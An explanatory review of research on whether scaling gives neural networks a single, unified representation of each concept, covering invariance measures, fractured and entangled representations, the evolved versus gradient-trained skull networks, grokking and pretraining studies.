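# Whether scaling gives neural networks a single representation of each concept

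## What does it mean for a network to have one representation of a concept?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks that learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. They can use the same concept in many forms. For example, they can add whether the problem is in English or French, in digits or words, in a school exercise or a line of code. A network that can do this might encode addition once and reuse it everywhere, or it might have a separate copy for each setting in which its training text used addition. The semantic consolidation hypothesis is that these copies merge as models get larger and train for longer, so that the way a model encodes a concept stops depending on the language, format or wording in which it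 appears.

Whether the hypothesis is true depends a good deal on what "one representation" means, and researchers have meant several things by it.

### What goes on inside a network

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them by multiplying and adding with numbers called parameters, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as turning every negative number into zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. Training sets the parameters, which then stay the same for every input. The lists passed between layers are called activations, and they change with the input. A representation is the pattern of activations that encodes something about the input.

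A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats the features of an input, meaning its identifiable properties, as directions in this space. If "plural" has the direction W₁ and "fruit" has the direction W₂, a phrase about several apples gives roughly x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where x₁ and x₂ measure how strongly each property is present. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen". A neuron is one slot in the list, so it is only one of very many directions, and a concept need not line up with any single neuron. The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis, but a fair amount of evidence supports it.

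### Invariance and selectivity

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, write the ideal of a single representation as an equation. Let x be an input that carries some concept, let f(x) be the network's encoding of it, and let t be any change that leaves the concept intact, such as a translation or a switch from an open question to multiple choice. The network has conceptual invariance if

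f(t(x)) = f(x) for every such t.

The representation should be invariant to surface form, the way the concept is presented, but should change when the concept itself changes. Translating "three apples" into "trois pommes" should not affect the representation of the number, but changing it to "four apples" should. Which changes count as surface changes depends on the concept. Replacing the apples with bricks is a surface change if the concept is *three*, but not if it is *fruit*.

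A network that produced the same activations for every input would satisfy the equation, but it would be useless. *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio, 2015) therefore pairs invariance with selectivity. Two inputs are equivalent if one of the permitted changes turns one into the other. Invariance means that equivalent inputs have the same representation, and selectivity means that only equivalent inputs do. If a network's representation of number meets both requirements, it is the same for "three apples" and "three bricks" but different for "four apples".

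The pair is useful because it lets a network learn from fewer examples. Anselmi and his co-authors consider a picture 100 pixels wide and high (the figures here are illustrative) with a small object, 10 by 10 pixels, somewhere in it. A simple linear learner that must handle every position works in 10,000 dimensions. If an earlier step moves the object to the centre, only 100 dimensions remain, and the learner needs about a hundredth of the examples. By the same reasoning, a network with an invariant representation of number could learn something about quantities from apples and apply it to bricks.

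The equation cannot hold for the network's total activity, because a model that must answer "three apples" has to represent apples somewhere, and that activity would differ for three bricks. The f in the equation must therefore be only part of the activity. Opiełka and colleagues apply the equation to the summed output of three attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Even there, the equality was only approximate, as the outputs for prompts about the same concept in different languages had an average similarity of 0.8, where 1 would mean they were identical.

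A graded measure is therefore more use than a yes or no. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, offer one for brains. Write s for the feature of interest (the number of objects), n for some other feature (their kind) and r for the neural response. H stands for entropy, a measure of how much something varies, I for the information that two things share, and a vertical bar for "once we fix". Then

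invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s).

Invariance depends on what share of the variation in the response the kind of object explains when the number is fixed. If it explains none, invariance is 1. A second measure, sensitivity, is I(s; r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the number that the response removes. It identifies responses that are invariant only because they are constant, since their sensitivity is zero.

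### Counting apples and counting bricks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a position paper by Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), names two ways a network can fall short of this ideal. A concept is fractured when separate mechanisms do the same job in different contexts, as when a model counts apples with one mechanism and bricks with another. Mechanisms are entangled when things that should be independent interfere with one another, as when the kind of object affects the count and bricks tend to come out one too many. The opposite of fractured is unified, where one mechanism counts everything, and the opposite of entangled is factored, where the number and the kind of object are kept separate so that either can change without the other.

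Kumar and his co-authors expect fracture and entanglement to occur together, but a model can have either without the other. A model with two excellent counters that never interfere with each other is fractured but not entangled, while one with a single counter that miscounts anything red is entangled but unified. Fracture is mostly harmful when something has to change. A programmer who has pasted the same routine into ten files must fix it ten times. Similarly, a network with separate counters for apples and bricks doesn't get better at counting bricks when it learns a better way to count apples.

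Factoring also requires fewer states. With ten numbers and twenty kinds of object, a network needs thirty states to encode number and kind separately, compared with 200 to encode every combination. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned the factored form even when they had enough dimensions for the joint one. Those transformers were trained on artificial sequences with independent hidden parts, which are very different from natural text.

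Features can share neurons even when the mechanism has no fault. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks that fit five features into two dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes some interference, but not much when the features seldom occur together. Kumar and his co-authors suspect that superposition in large models results from fractured and entangled circuitry. The small networks suggest that it may instead result from a shortage of dimensions, so an overlap between "apple" and "three" is weak evidence by itself that the counting mechanism is faulty.

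### Three claims, each stronger than the last

Saying that a model has one representation of number can mean three things. The weakest claim, the readout claim, is that the number can be read out from the model's activations in every context. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover a property from the activations. A stronger claim, the likeness claim, is that the activations that encode the number are alike in every context. The strongest, the mechanism claim, is that the model counts with the same mechanism in every context.

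The readout claim can hold even when a network has no shared representation of a concept. For example, a network could have one counter for apples and another for bricks. Given a list of apples, the apple counter writes its total along a direction *a*. Given a list of bricks, the brick counter writes its total along a direction *b*, at right angles to *a*. Three apples then give the activation 3*a*, and three bricks give 3*b*. A probe that adds the components along *a* and *b* returns three in both cases, as the readout claim requires. But the two activations have no component in common, and no part of the network counts both apples and bricks.

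Suppose both counters copy their totals, a few layers later, onto a shared direction *c*. Anyone who looks only at the later layers will find the same activation, 3*c*, for three apples and three bricks. The mechanism claim is still false, because damaging the brick counter would not affect the counting of apples.

In real models too, the attention heads that respond most consistently to a concept across formats can be mostly different from the heads that help produce the right answer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested seven concepts, such as *antonym* and *plural*, and ranked the attention heads of four language models in two ways. The first ranking was by how similar a head's activity was whenever the concept was the same, whatever the format. The second was by how much copying a head's activity into a corrupted prompt helped restore the right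 answer. The top twenty heads in the two rankings had between zero and four heads in common.

Their results also expose a weakness in the idea of a ladder of claims. When the researchers copied activity from one format into another, the same heads drove the answers. But the combined activity of those heads for a given concept in open questions lay nearly at right angles to their activity for the same concept in multiple choice, so the shared heads encoded the concept differently in each format. The mechanism claim therefore includes the likeness claim only if "the same machinery" means the same operation on the same code, which a list of shared components does not establish.

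A probe can recover a concept from a network's activations even when the network answers wrongly. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven chat models, all from families released in 2024 and early 2025, how many items were in a bracketed list of three to fifteen. Several did badly, and in odd ways. In one comparison, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was right on every list of ten items but on only 5% of lists of eleven. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true count from its activations 85 to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a control with shuffled labels. The probes failed on lists outside the range of lengths they were trained on, so they found a count that held only within that range, not a general sense of quantity.

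### Why right answers do not settle the matter

A network that counts apples and bricks with two separate procedures gives the same answers as a network that uses one procedure for both, provided all the procedures work, so the answers alone can't show which kind of network produced them. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull by very different internal means. Their example from language models is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. When asked to total 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered nine in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten in all three. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues observe that this might mean the separate procedures had merged, or only that each had become good enough for its own kind of object.

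They seem too quick to take the original mistake as a clear sign of fracture. Two prompts with three trials each are thin evidence, and the counting experiments suggest that GPT-3 may have represented the correct total internally but failed to carry it through to the output. Errors that look the same can also have different causes. Ait Hou and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 27B both tended to give a nearby even number for an odd-length list. Rescaling the output of one late component corrected 20 to 25% of the failures in two Qwen models and about 5% in Gemma.

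Evidence for the mechanism claim has to come from changing the network's internal states. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by transplanting the internal states at the last eight items of one list into a run on another. If those states carry a running count, the model should start from the transplanted total and add the remaining items. Its answer matched that prediction exactly in 10 of 13 held-out cases and to within one item in 12, while sham transplants changed nothing. This shows that the model uses the count in those states. To show that apples and bricks share a counter, one would transplant the count from a list of apples into a list of bricks.

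Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about how the brain represents number. Pohl and colleagues review research on the parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the head. Disabling it impairs judgements of quantity, so it is clearly involved in processing number. Some experiments found that its responses were the same for sights and sounds, or for dots and numerals. Others found that they changed with the size of the items, as if the cells encoded a blend of "how many" and "how big". One proposal to reconcile these findings is that the brain separates number from size only when a task requires it. Pohl and colleagues also warn against concluding too much when responses differ between the senses, since sight and hearing may each have a good representation of the same thing. Kumar and colleagues would call this fracture, but it is not obviously a defect.

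### Scale, and similarity between models

"Scale" can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training, and there is no reason to expect all three to have the same effect. More parameters give a network room for one good mechanism for counting, or for a dozen mediocre ones. More data brings more kinds of things to count, which should make a separate mechanism for each harder to maintain, though Kumar and his co-authors allow that it might just produce more fractured representations that score better. Longer training on the same data adds neither room nor variety, so any merging would have to come from further adjustment of what the network already has. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 cannot separate these effects, because OpenAI never published GPT-4's size or training data. Comparing the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which Opiełka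 and his co-authors studied, comes closer to varying only the number of parameters.

Unity within a model is also different from similarity between models. Two models could each have separate counters for apples and bricks, laid out in exactly the same way. A comparison would show that the models are nearly identical, even though both are fractured. Two other models could each have a single counter but encode its totals so differently that a comparison would show little in common.

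## Why do some researchers doubt that scaling unifies representations?

The hope that networks form better concepts as they improve is older than today's chatbots. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) reported that Olah, who had worked on several well-known methods for looking inside networks, expected a model's abstractions to go from confused to crisp as the model got better. Crisp abstractions need not be unified, since a model could have one crisp counter for apples and another for bricks. But predicting either crispness or unity means expecting the disorder inside a network to go away as the network improves.

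John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to hope that scaling unifies representations. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* starts from the observation that usually only a short summary of a physical system matters to anything far away from it. Someone across the room from a kettle may care how hot the water is, but not where each molecule is. Wentworth's hypothesis is that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that a wide variety of learners, human or artificial, will arrive at roughly the same ones. If there is one natural concept of number, a network with enough experience ought to find it. But inferring that the network will have only one copy goes beyond Wentworth's claim, which is about agreement between learners. Two learners can agree while both have duplicate copies. The hypothesis itself is also disputed. *Natural Abstractions*, a later review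 that proves several of its theoretical results, criticises the research programme's progress, methods and relevance to AI alignment. Another reason for doubt is that human languages and academic fields divide up the world differently, although human brains are much alike.

Kumar and colleagues use the term "representational optimism" for the belief that good representations develop on their own as data and computing power grow. They admit that people rarely state this belief outright. Their example is a passage from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 that describes the recent history of language modelling as a series of stronger and more flexible representations, though OpenAI may only have been using the word loosely. But it is common to infer that a model that performs better must also have better internal representations, and Kumar and colleagues try to refute this inference with a counterexample.

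### One skull, two networks

The counterexample uses networks so small that one can see everything they do. A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, takes a pixel's horizontal coordinate x, vertical coordinate y and distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network at every position produces a picture that completely records its behaviour over that area. Each neuron inside the network can be pictured too, by colouring every position according to how active the neuron is there.

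CPPNs mix several kinds of neuron, some of which make regular patterns easy to produce. One kind computes 2e^(−x²) − 1, a bell-shaped curve with the same value at x and −x. The picture it produces is therefore symmetric from left to right, and so is anything built on that neuron alone.

The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred CPPN pictures. The site showed fifteen pictures at a time, and a visitor chose one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then produced the next generation by altering the parents' weights (the strengths of their connections) and occasionally adding neurons or connections, so the networks started small and grew. Visitors could also publish a picture for others to breed further. They didn't need a goal, and someone whose egg began to look like a teapot could breed for a teapot instead.

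Kumar and colleagues also trained a network to produce the same skull using gradient descent, the ordinary training method, which measures the error in a network's output and repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce it. They first used the evolved network's own wiring, in which some connections skip several layers, but gradient descent got stuck from all three random starting points. So they rebuilt the network in regular layers, replacing each connection that skipped layers with a chain of neurons that pass the value along unchanged. The rebuilt network computes exactly what the original did, so the new architecture can represent the evolved solution. They then replaced the weights with random ones and ran gradient descent for 100,000 steps on every pixel of a 256-by-256 image. The trained network produced a skull that looks the same as the original.

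The two networks look very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. It has only 24 distinct neuron pictures, not counting copies that neurons pass along, and some correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network has far more distinct pictures. Most are lopsided and patchy, with fine ripples that look little like a skull, and none of the twelve layers below the output shows symmetry.

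The researchers also ran weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight at a time and watched the picture change. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the sweeps warp the picture and almost always break its symmetry. This network's representation is fractured, because separate parts of it draw the skull's two halves. The researchers chose the printed sweeps to show both networks at their best, but they released all the others too. A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the fruit. In the trained apple network, a weight that changes the size of the fruit also changes the stem, so the representation is entangled.

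Kumar and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the fixed target and the order in which a network acquires its features, rather than simply from using evolution or gradient descent. They point to an earlier experiment that used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people choosing along the way. The resulting networks needed more neurons and connections than the originals, so the evolutionary algorithm alone doesn't explain why the originals were tidy.

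### What a skull has to do with scale

In Kumar and colleagues' analogy, the whole picture corresponds to everything a language model can do, and each pixel to one input with its answer. The trained skull is like a model that answers every possible question correctly but has no single mechanism for the most obvious regularity in its subject. Scaling reliably improves the score, but if two networks with practically the same score can differ this much inside, a better score is not enough to show that the representation has improved. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues in causal terms that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed but predict different results under an intervention.

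The difference matters more if it affects what a network can learn next. Lehman and Stanley (2026), who also co-wrote the skull paper, tested one such effect in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. Networks that train on new material tend to lose what they learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Lehman and Stanley built a network by hand to compute y = |x|, a V-shaped function, using one mechanism for both arms. They then retrained it on the right arm only, towards a shallower slope and back again, twenty times. The left arm was damaged much less than in networks that had learned the V by gradient descent, but only when the slope changed in small steps. The advantage vanished when the new target was a saw-tooth.

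They did the same with the Picbreeder pictures, retraining each network on one region and measuring the damage everywhere else. The evolved skull stayed intact through thirty cycles in which its mouth opened and closed. The gradient-trained skulls steadily decayed, even after a search for the depth, width and type of neuron that would protect them best. When the new material was an X on one side of the face, all the networks forgot a great deal, including the evolved one. So a unified representation protects a network against some changes but not others. Most of the test changes came from sweeping the evolved networks' own weights, which may have favored those networks. The benefit also appeared for two changes an image-editing model made to the skull, though other edits worked less well.

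In one control, Lehman and Stanley added spare neurons to every layer of the evolved networks, connected so weakly that the pictures stayed the same at first. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot, in every task. They argue that gradient descent uses the spare neurons to build new features, and nothing makes those features fit the old organisation. This suggests that size alone needn't help, but it is a poor guide to large language models, which have all their neurons from the start and train on far more than one corner of one picture.

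### How much can one picture prove?

Training put almost no pressure on the skull network to share anything between the two halves of the skull. Every pixel was in the training set, so the network never had to predict an unfamiliar one, and it had enough weights to draw each side separately. A language model, by contrast, keeps receiving new sentences, so a rule that covers thousands of them is more useful than a thousand special cases.

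Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if one network had to draw two skulls, with an extra input specifying which one, or four, or eight, or trillions. At some point the network might learn that skulls are symmetric and switch to a single mechanism, which they call holistic unification. Or it might only add more fractured mechanisms while its error falls. They left the experiment to future work, which is a large gap in the argument because this is the experiment that would vary the amount of data.

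Another objection is that a feature need not line up with any single neuron, so a tidy representation might look messy in pictures of individual neurons. Kumar and colleagues address this with two further analyses. First, they used principal component analysis to find the directions along which a layer's activity varies most, and drew pictures of those directions instead. The trained skull network looked slightly more organised, but still far less so than the evolved one. Second, they changed groups of weights in random directions, which amounts to sweeping one weight after rotating the layer at random. The evolved network still gave orderly, symmetric variations, while the trained one gave distortions.

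A simple argument supports this view in the case of symmetry. If every feature f in a layer satisfies f(−x, y) = f(x, y), then every weighted sum of those features does too, so rotating a fully symmetric layer can't make it look lopsided. The trained network's layers do look lopsided, so they are not fully symmetric in any basis.

They could still be partly symmetric, though. Suppose a layer has a symmetric feature *s* and a feature *a* that is active only on the left, and its two neurons carry *s* + *a* and *s* − *a*. Both neurons look lopsided, but adding them gives 2*s*. Principal component analysis need not find *s*, because it picks out directions by how much activity varies along them, not by how symmetric they are. A random direction will almost never match *s* either. A better test would search each layer for the direction whose activity is most alike at mirrored positions. The paper's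 analyses make it very likely that symmetry organises the evolved network far more than the trained one, but they leave open whether the trained network has some features that serve both sides and are mixed with others.

The comparison is also uneven because the networks were shaped by different information. Gradient descent received the colours of the pixels, while the Picbreeder networks came from a long series of choices by people, who like symmetry and tend to keep breeding pictures whose offspring look interesting. Lehman and Stanley say that Picbreeder favours networks in which small changes produce variations that people find compelling. A weight sweep is a small change that a person then judges, so the evolved networks were tested on something they had been selected for. Their organisation is still real, but it shows what is possible with a great deal of human guidance, not what one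 should expect from a better learning algorithm. The target was also a picture that a compact, regular network was already known to produce, which is not true of most pictures.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), an independent group, tested other pictures in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. When they kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network but gave it new random weights, gradient descent could learn partly symmetric features, though only with the right settings. They also developed a way to recover such features from densely wired networks. It compares the neuron pictures within each layer, deletes one neuron from any pair whose pictures are nearly the same, retrains the remaining network and repeats. In one case this cut 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neuron pictures were clearer and more symmetric. Three standard methods of pruning to the same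 size had no such effect. The group's method also gave some good results on images from outside Picbreeder, but weaker ones on scenes with busy backgrounds.

These results count equally against the idea that gradient descent can't find regular features and the idea that bigger networks are better. Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of its weights they could disturb while a vision-language model still recognised the object. The score peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell with more or fewer layers. It is a rough measure, since a picture can remain recognisable as a skull even if the network represents its two halves separately. It is also unclear how much of the regularity existed before pruning, because each round of pruning was followed by more training.

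Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, got tidier networks by changing what training rewards. (Lehman and Stanley are among the authors here as well.) They first repeated the butterfly experiment and got the same disorderly result from gradient descent. Then they trained a second network alongside the first. In one version, its job was to squeeze each neuron's picture into two numbers and rebuild the picture from them. The main network then had to minimise

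total error = error on the butterfly + λ × error in rebuilding the neuron pictures,

where λ sets how much the second term counts. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the added term favours them. The resulting butterflies had more symmetric neurons, some of which clearly showed the main shape of the wings. Success varied with the random starting weights, and the butterfly's small body came out slightly wrong.

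Gradient descent can evidently reach better-organised solutions when something in the training favours them. Researchers disagree about whether scale, in the form of enough varied data, would favour them without an added term. The picture experiments provide almost no evidence on this, because all three of these later papers, like the original, train a separate network for each picture. The closest evidence in Sheppard and colleagues comes from arithmetic. A small transformer trained on half of all division problems modulo 97 eventually solved the other half, with regular patterns in its activations, even without the added term, which only made this happen sooner.

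### Signs of fracture in language models

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on odd inconsistencies in behaviour, such as GPT-3's trouble with chickens, ducks and geese. In April 2025, they also tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, by giving it a row of seven numbers and asking it to replace the first, third, fifth and seventh. It succeeded in all three attempts. When they made almost the same request about the sentence "I am coming for tomorrow that way", it failed all three times.

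Three failures are weak evidence by themselves, since a model that succeeded 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row about once in twenty. The larger problem is that the two tasks differ. Changing "I" to "You" makes the next word, "am", ungrammatical, and in all three answers the model changed "am" to "are" or "were", although it was supposed to leave that word alone. Numbers in a sequence don't have to agree with each other grammatically. The model may well have had one procedure for replacing items by position, which its strong tendency to write grammatical English then overrode. The researchers note this as a hint of entanglement, which describes the result better than fracture does. A better test for fracture would use a list of unrelated words.

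In their third example, the image generator that OpenAI released with GPT-4o in March 2025 could draw a man with an extra thumb every time they asked, but it could not draw an ape with one. They conclude that the model understands "with an extra thumb" only for human hands. However, some of the ape hands were also missing a finger, so the model may have just been bad at drawing ape hands.

OpenAI has released several newer models since these tests. The most recent behavioural result that Sheppard and colleagues cite is from Dong and co-authors (2026), who found that GPT-5 did 18.3% worse at following instructions after changes to the prompt that preserved its meaning. This is better evidence than a handful of trials, and it shows that surface form still affected a much stronger model. But the drop could have come either from separate representations for different wordings or from a single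 representation that unusual wording makes harder to access.

As evidence on the other side, Sheppard and colleagues also cite findings from several groups that language models arrange counts, days of the week and colours along smooth, orderly shapes in activation space, as one would expect of a good representation. But a model that arranges weekdays in a circle in one kind of text may not use the same circle in another.

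Kumar and colleagues are not quite consistent about what changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. They first leave open whether the model's procedures for adding had merged or only improved. Later in the same paper, they write that GPT-4 seems to have undergone holistic unification, presumably because it saw many more examples of simple arithmetic. The earlier, more cautious view is better, since GPT-4's right answers fit both explanations.

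Kumar and colleagues argue that even if more examples do unify a model's representation of a concept, the training data will contain few examples of anything at the edge of human knowledge, such as new scientific hypotheses or new kinds of art. They expect representations to remain fractured there, which is also where people would most like models to be good.

Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have unified representations of well-covered topics and fractured ones of topics with little data, which would reconcile the evidence. This is plausible, but it makes the doubters' position hard to test from a model's outputs. As Sheppard and colleagues point out, any published failure can end up in the next model's training data, and then the failure disappears even if the representation is still fractured. A fairer test would be to compare the internal representations of common and rare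 concepts in a single model's training data. If better coverage unifies representations, the common concepts should keep the same representation across contexts more often than the rare ones, even where the model gets both right.

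## Why might training merge separate copies of a concept, and why might it not?

If a network counts apples and bricks correctly using two separate circuits, merging them would not reduce its errors, so training to reduce error does not by itself favour merging. Something else would have to cause the merger, such as a shortage of neurons, a penalty on large weights, or new examples that one of the circuits gets wrong.

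### More tasks, more room and simpler solutions

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, try to explain why different models seem to represent data in increasingly similar ways. They propose three pressures that could act as models scale, and each is also a reason to expect one model to merge separate copies of a concept.

One reason training might merge separate copies of a concept is that each added task rules out some representations, so fewer work for a hundred tasks than for ten. A single representation of number that works for every kind of object should still work as tasks are added. But a thousand separate counters, each for a different kind of object, would still work too if the network had room for them. More tasks favour sharing only when the network lacks room for separate counters, or when the tasks include objects that no existing counter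 can handle.

Greater capacity could also favor merging. If there is a best representation for a given training objective, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, because it can express more functions than a small one. This leads to merging only if the best representation is also a unified one. Extra capacity also leaves room for duplicates, which could work against merging.

Huh and his co-authors acknowledge that nothing in the training data stops a billion-parameter model from learning an overly complicated representation. They argue that networks are biased towards simple solutions, and they expect this bias to get stronger as networks grow. Some of it can come from weight decay, a common training method that keeps shrinking the weights, in effect penalizing the sum of their squares. Suppose a network has separate counters for apples and bricks, and the squared weights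 in each add up to C. The total for both is 2C, while the total for a shared counter is C + r, where r comes from the extra connections that bring both apples and bricks to it. Merging reduces the total if r is less than C, so weight decay favours sharing an elaborate mechanism but may not favour sharing a trivial one.

Even when merging two copies would reduce the total weight, gradient descent may not merge them. It moves in small steps, and weakening the brick counter immediately increases the error unless the apple counter already handles some bricks. The trained skull network also counts against any strong version of the claim that training favors simple solutions, since a much tidier solution existed and training didn't find it.

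### From memorised answers to a rule

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that a small transformer could get all its training examples right and then, after much more training on them, suddenly begin to solve examples it had never seen. They called this grokking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a sign that more training steps alone can turn memorisation into understanding.

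Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where totals wrap around at 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network trained on only some of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon reached 100% accuracy on those, while its accuracy on the others stayed low, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. Much later, it learned a rule that worked for both.

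The rule treats numbers as rotations. The network turns each number a into an angle θₐ = 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number called a frequency. It then combines the angles for a and b using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b.

A full turn returns to the starting point, so the sum wraps around at 113 automatically. The network scores each possible answer c by cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which equals 1 only when c is correct. With a single frequency, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, barely below the correct one. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies, each of which gives high scores to different wrong answers. Every frequency contributes to every sum, so using several of them isn't fracture.

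Because the researchers knew the rule, they could track it during training. They measured the network's error with only the key frequencies kept, which shows how well the rule works by itself. They also measured it with only the key frequencies removed, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers. Both measures changed smoothly before the sudden jump in accuracy. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists the three phases that Nanda and his co-authors identified: memorisation, circuit formation (when the rule develops alongside the memorised answers) and cleanup (when the memorised answers disappear). The jump happens during cleanup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers act as noise that interferes with the rule until the rule is strong enough to compete.

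Weight decay could explain the cleanup. Memorising takes more weight with each new sum, while the rule takes the same weight however many sums there are. With enough sums in the training set, the rule takes less weight than memorising, and weight decay gradually removes the memorised answers that the network no longer needs. If there are too few, memorising takes less weight, so weight decay doesn't favour the rule. Kumar and colleagues point out that Nanda and his co-authors found grokking to depend on the exact amounts of weight decay and data. They suspect grokking would be even harder to produce in a model that is learning many skills at once.

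Grokking shows that training can dismantle circuitry that still gives right answers, but that circuitry stores thousands of separate answers and fails on any sum outside the training set. Two working counters already generalize within their own domains, and merging them saves at most half their weight. The push to merge two good rules should therefore be much weaker than the push to replace a long list with one rule. A simple task can also have more than one natural solution. Zhong and colleagues found that transformers solve modular addition with one of two algorithms, known as the clock and the pizza.

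### Looking for grokking in language models

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, usually goes through an enormous body of text about once, whereas grokking experiments go through a small dataset hundreds or thousands of times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that researchers have not shown that the quantitative findings about grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining. Two recent studies nevertheless found something similar to grokking in pretraining.

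Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten snapshots of OLMoE, an open 7-billion-parameter model, taken at equal intervals during its pretraining. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that this design might force several experts to learn the same principle separately. Li, Fan and Zhou recorded the sequence of experts each text passed through. Early in pretraining, nearly all texts took the same route. The routes diverged as the model memorised individual texts, then became more alike again after its error on those texts levelled off. This late convergence was strongest in the early layers, while routes in the final layer became more varied.

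The model's scores on mathematics, code and other benchmarks rose as the routes converged, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 in absolute value. These correlations are weak evidence of a link, because they come from at most ten snapshots, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly. "Memorised" is also a loose term, meaning that the error on a text was low and stable, which can be true of a predictable text before the model has trained on it. And two texts can pass through the same experts without having the same representation. A test for consolidation would compare the routes of texts that express the same concept in different forms.

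Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and his co-authors fine-tuned each snapshot before testing it, so the improvements may not come from pretraining alone. They also object that Li and his co-authors did not compare material the model had seen with material it had not. They make this comparison for grammar in their own study. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested whether the models preferred correct sentences to nearly identical incorrect ones. They then separated the test sentences by whether the key phrase, such as "this sketch", had appeared word for word in the training text.

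Accuracy reached 80% on the familiar phrases first, and on the unfamiliar ones 100 to 900 steps later, a much shorter delay than in classic grokking. The researchers chose the five grammatical patterns they analysed from 67 sets of sentences, excluding those that the models learned too early, too late or from too few familiar phrases. They also dropped what would have been a sixth pattern because it showed no delay. Because of this selection, the results show that such delays occur, but not how common they are.

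Muckatira and her co-authors also subtracted the activations for each incorrect sentence from those for its correct partner. After the models had generalised, these differences spread over more directions in activation space. This could happen even if the models had consolidated the concept, because the researchers subtracted the average difference before counting the directions. That step would have removed any single direction for "grammatical" that all the sentences had come to share. In a separate test, the average difference generally became better at separating correct from incorrect sentences, although for one pattern it stayed close to chance. Both results are compatible with a shared direction that gets stronger while the remaining differences become more varied.

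### How much data does it take to recognise synonyms?

A network might also merge two forms because it was trained on enough examples to reveal that they are interchangeable. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many examples this takes in an artificial setting called the Random Hierarchy Model.

The model generates data much as a grammar generates sentences. It starts from a class, such as "face". Each class has m alternative descriptions, and each description is a short string of s high-level features. Each of those features has m alternative strings of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The alternatives for a single feature are synonyms. Random rules decide which strings stand for which features, except that no string can stand for two features. The network receives only the lowest-level string and has to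 name the class. With n_c classes, a deep network needs roughly

P* = n_c × mᴸ

training examples.

With 10 classes, 8 synonyms per feature and 3 levels, the network can learn the task from 10 × 8³ = 5,120 inputs. If each feature expands into a pair (s = 2), an input is 8 symbols long. Producing one takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices, each among 8 synonyms, so there are 10 × 8⁷ possible inputs, or about 21 million. The network therefore needs to see only 1/4,096 of them.

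The formula comes from how often synonyms occur with each class. Two synonymous pairs stand for the same feature, so when they appear in the same position, they occur with any given class at the same rate. Pairs with different meanings usually don't. A learner can therefore identify synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs with each class, once it has enough examples to distinguish real differences from chance.

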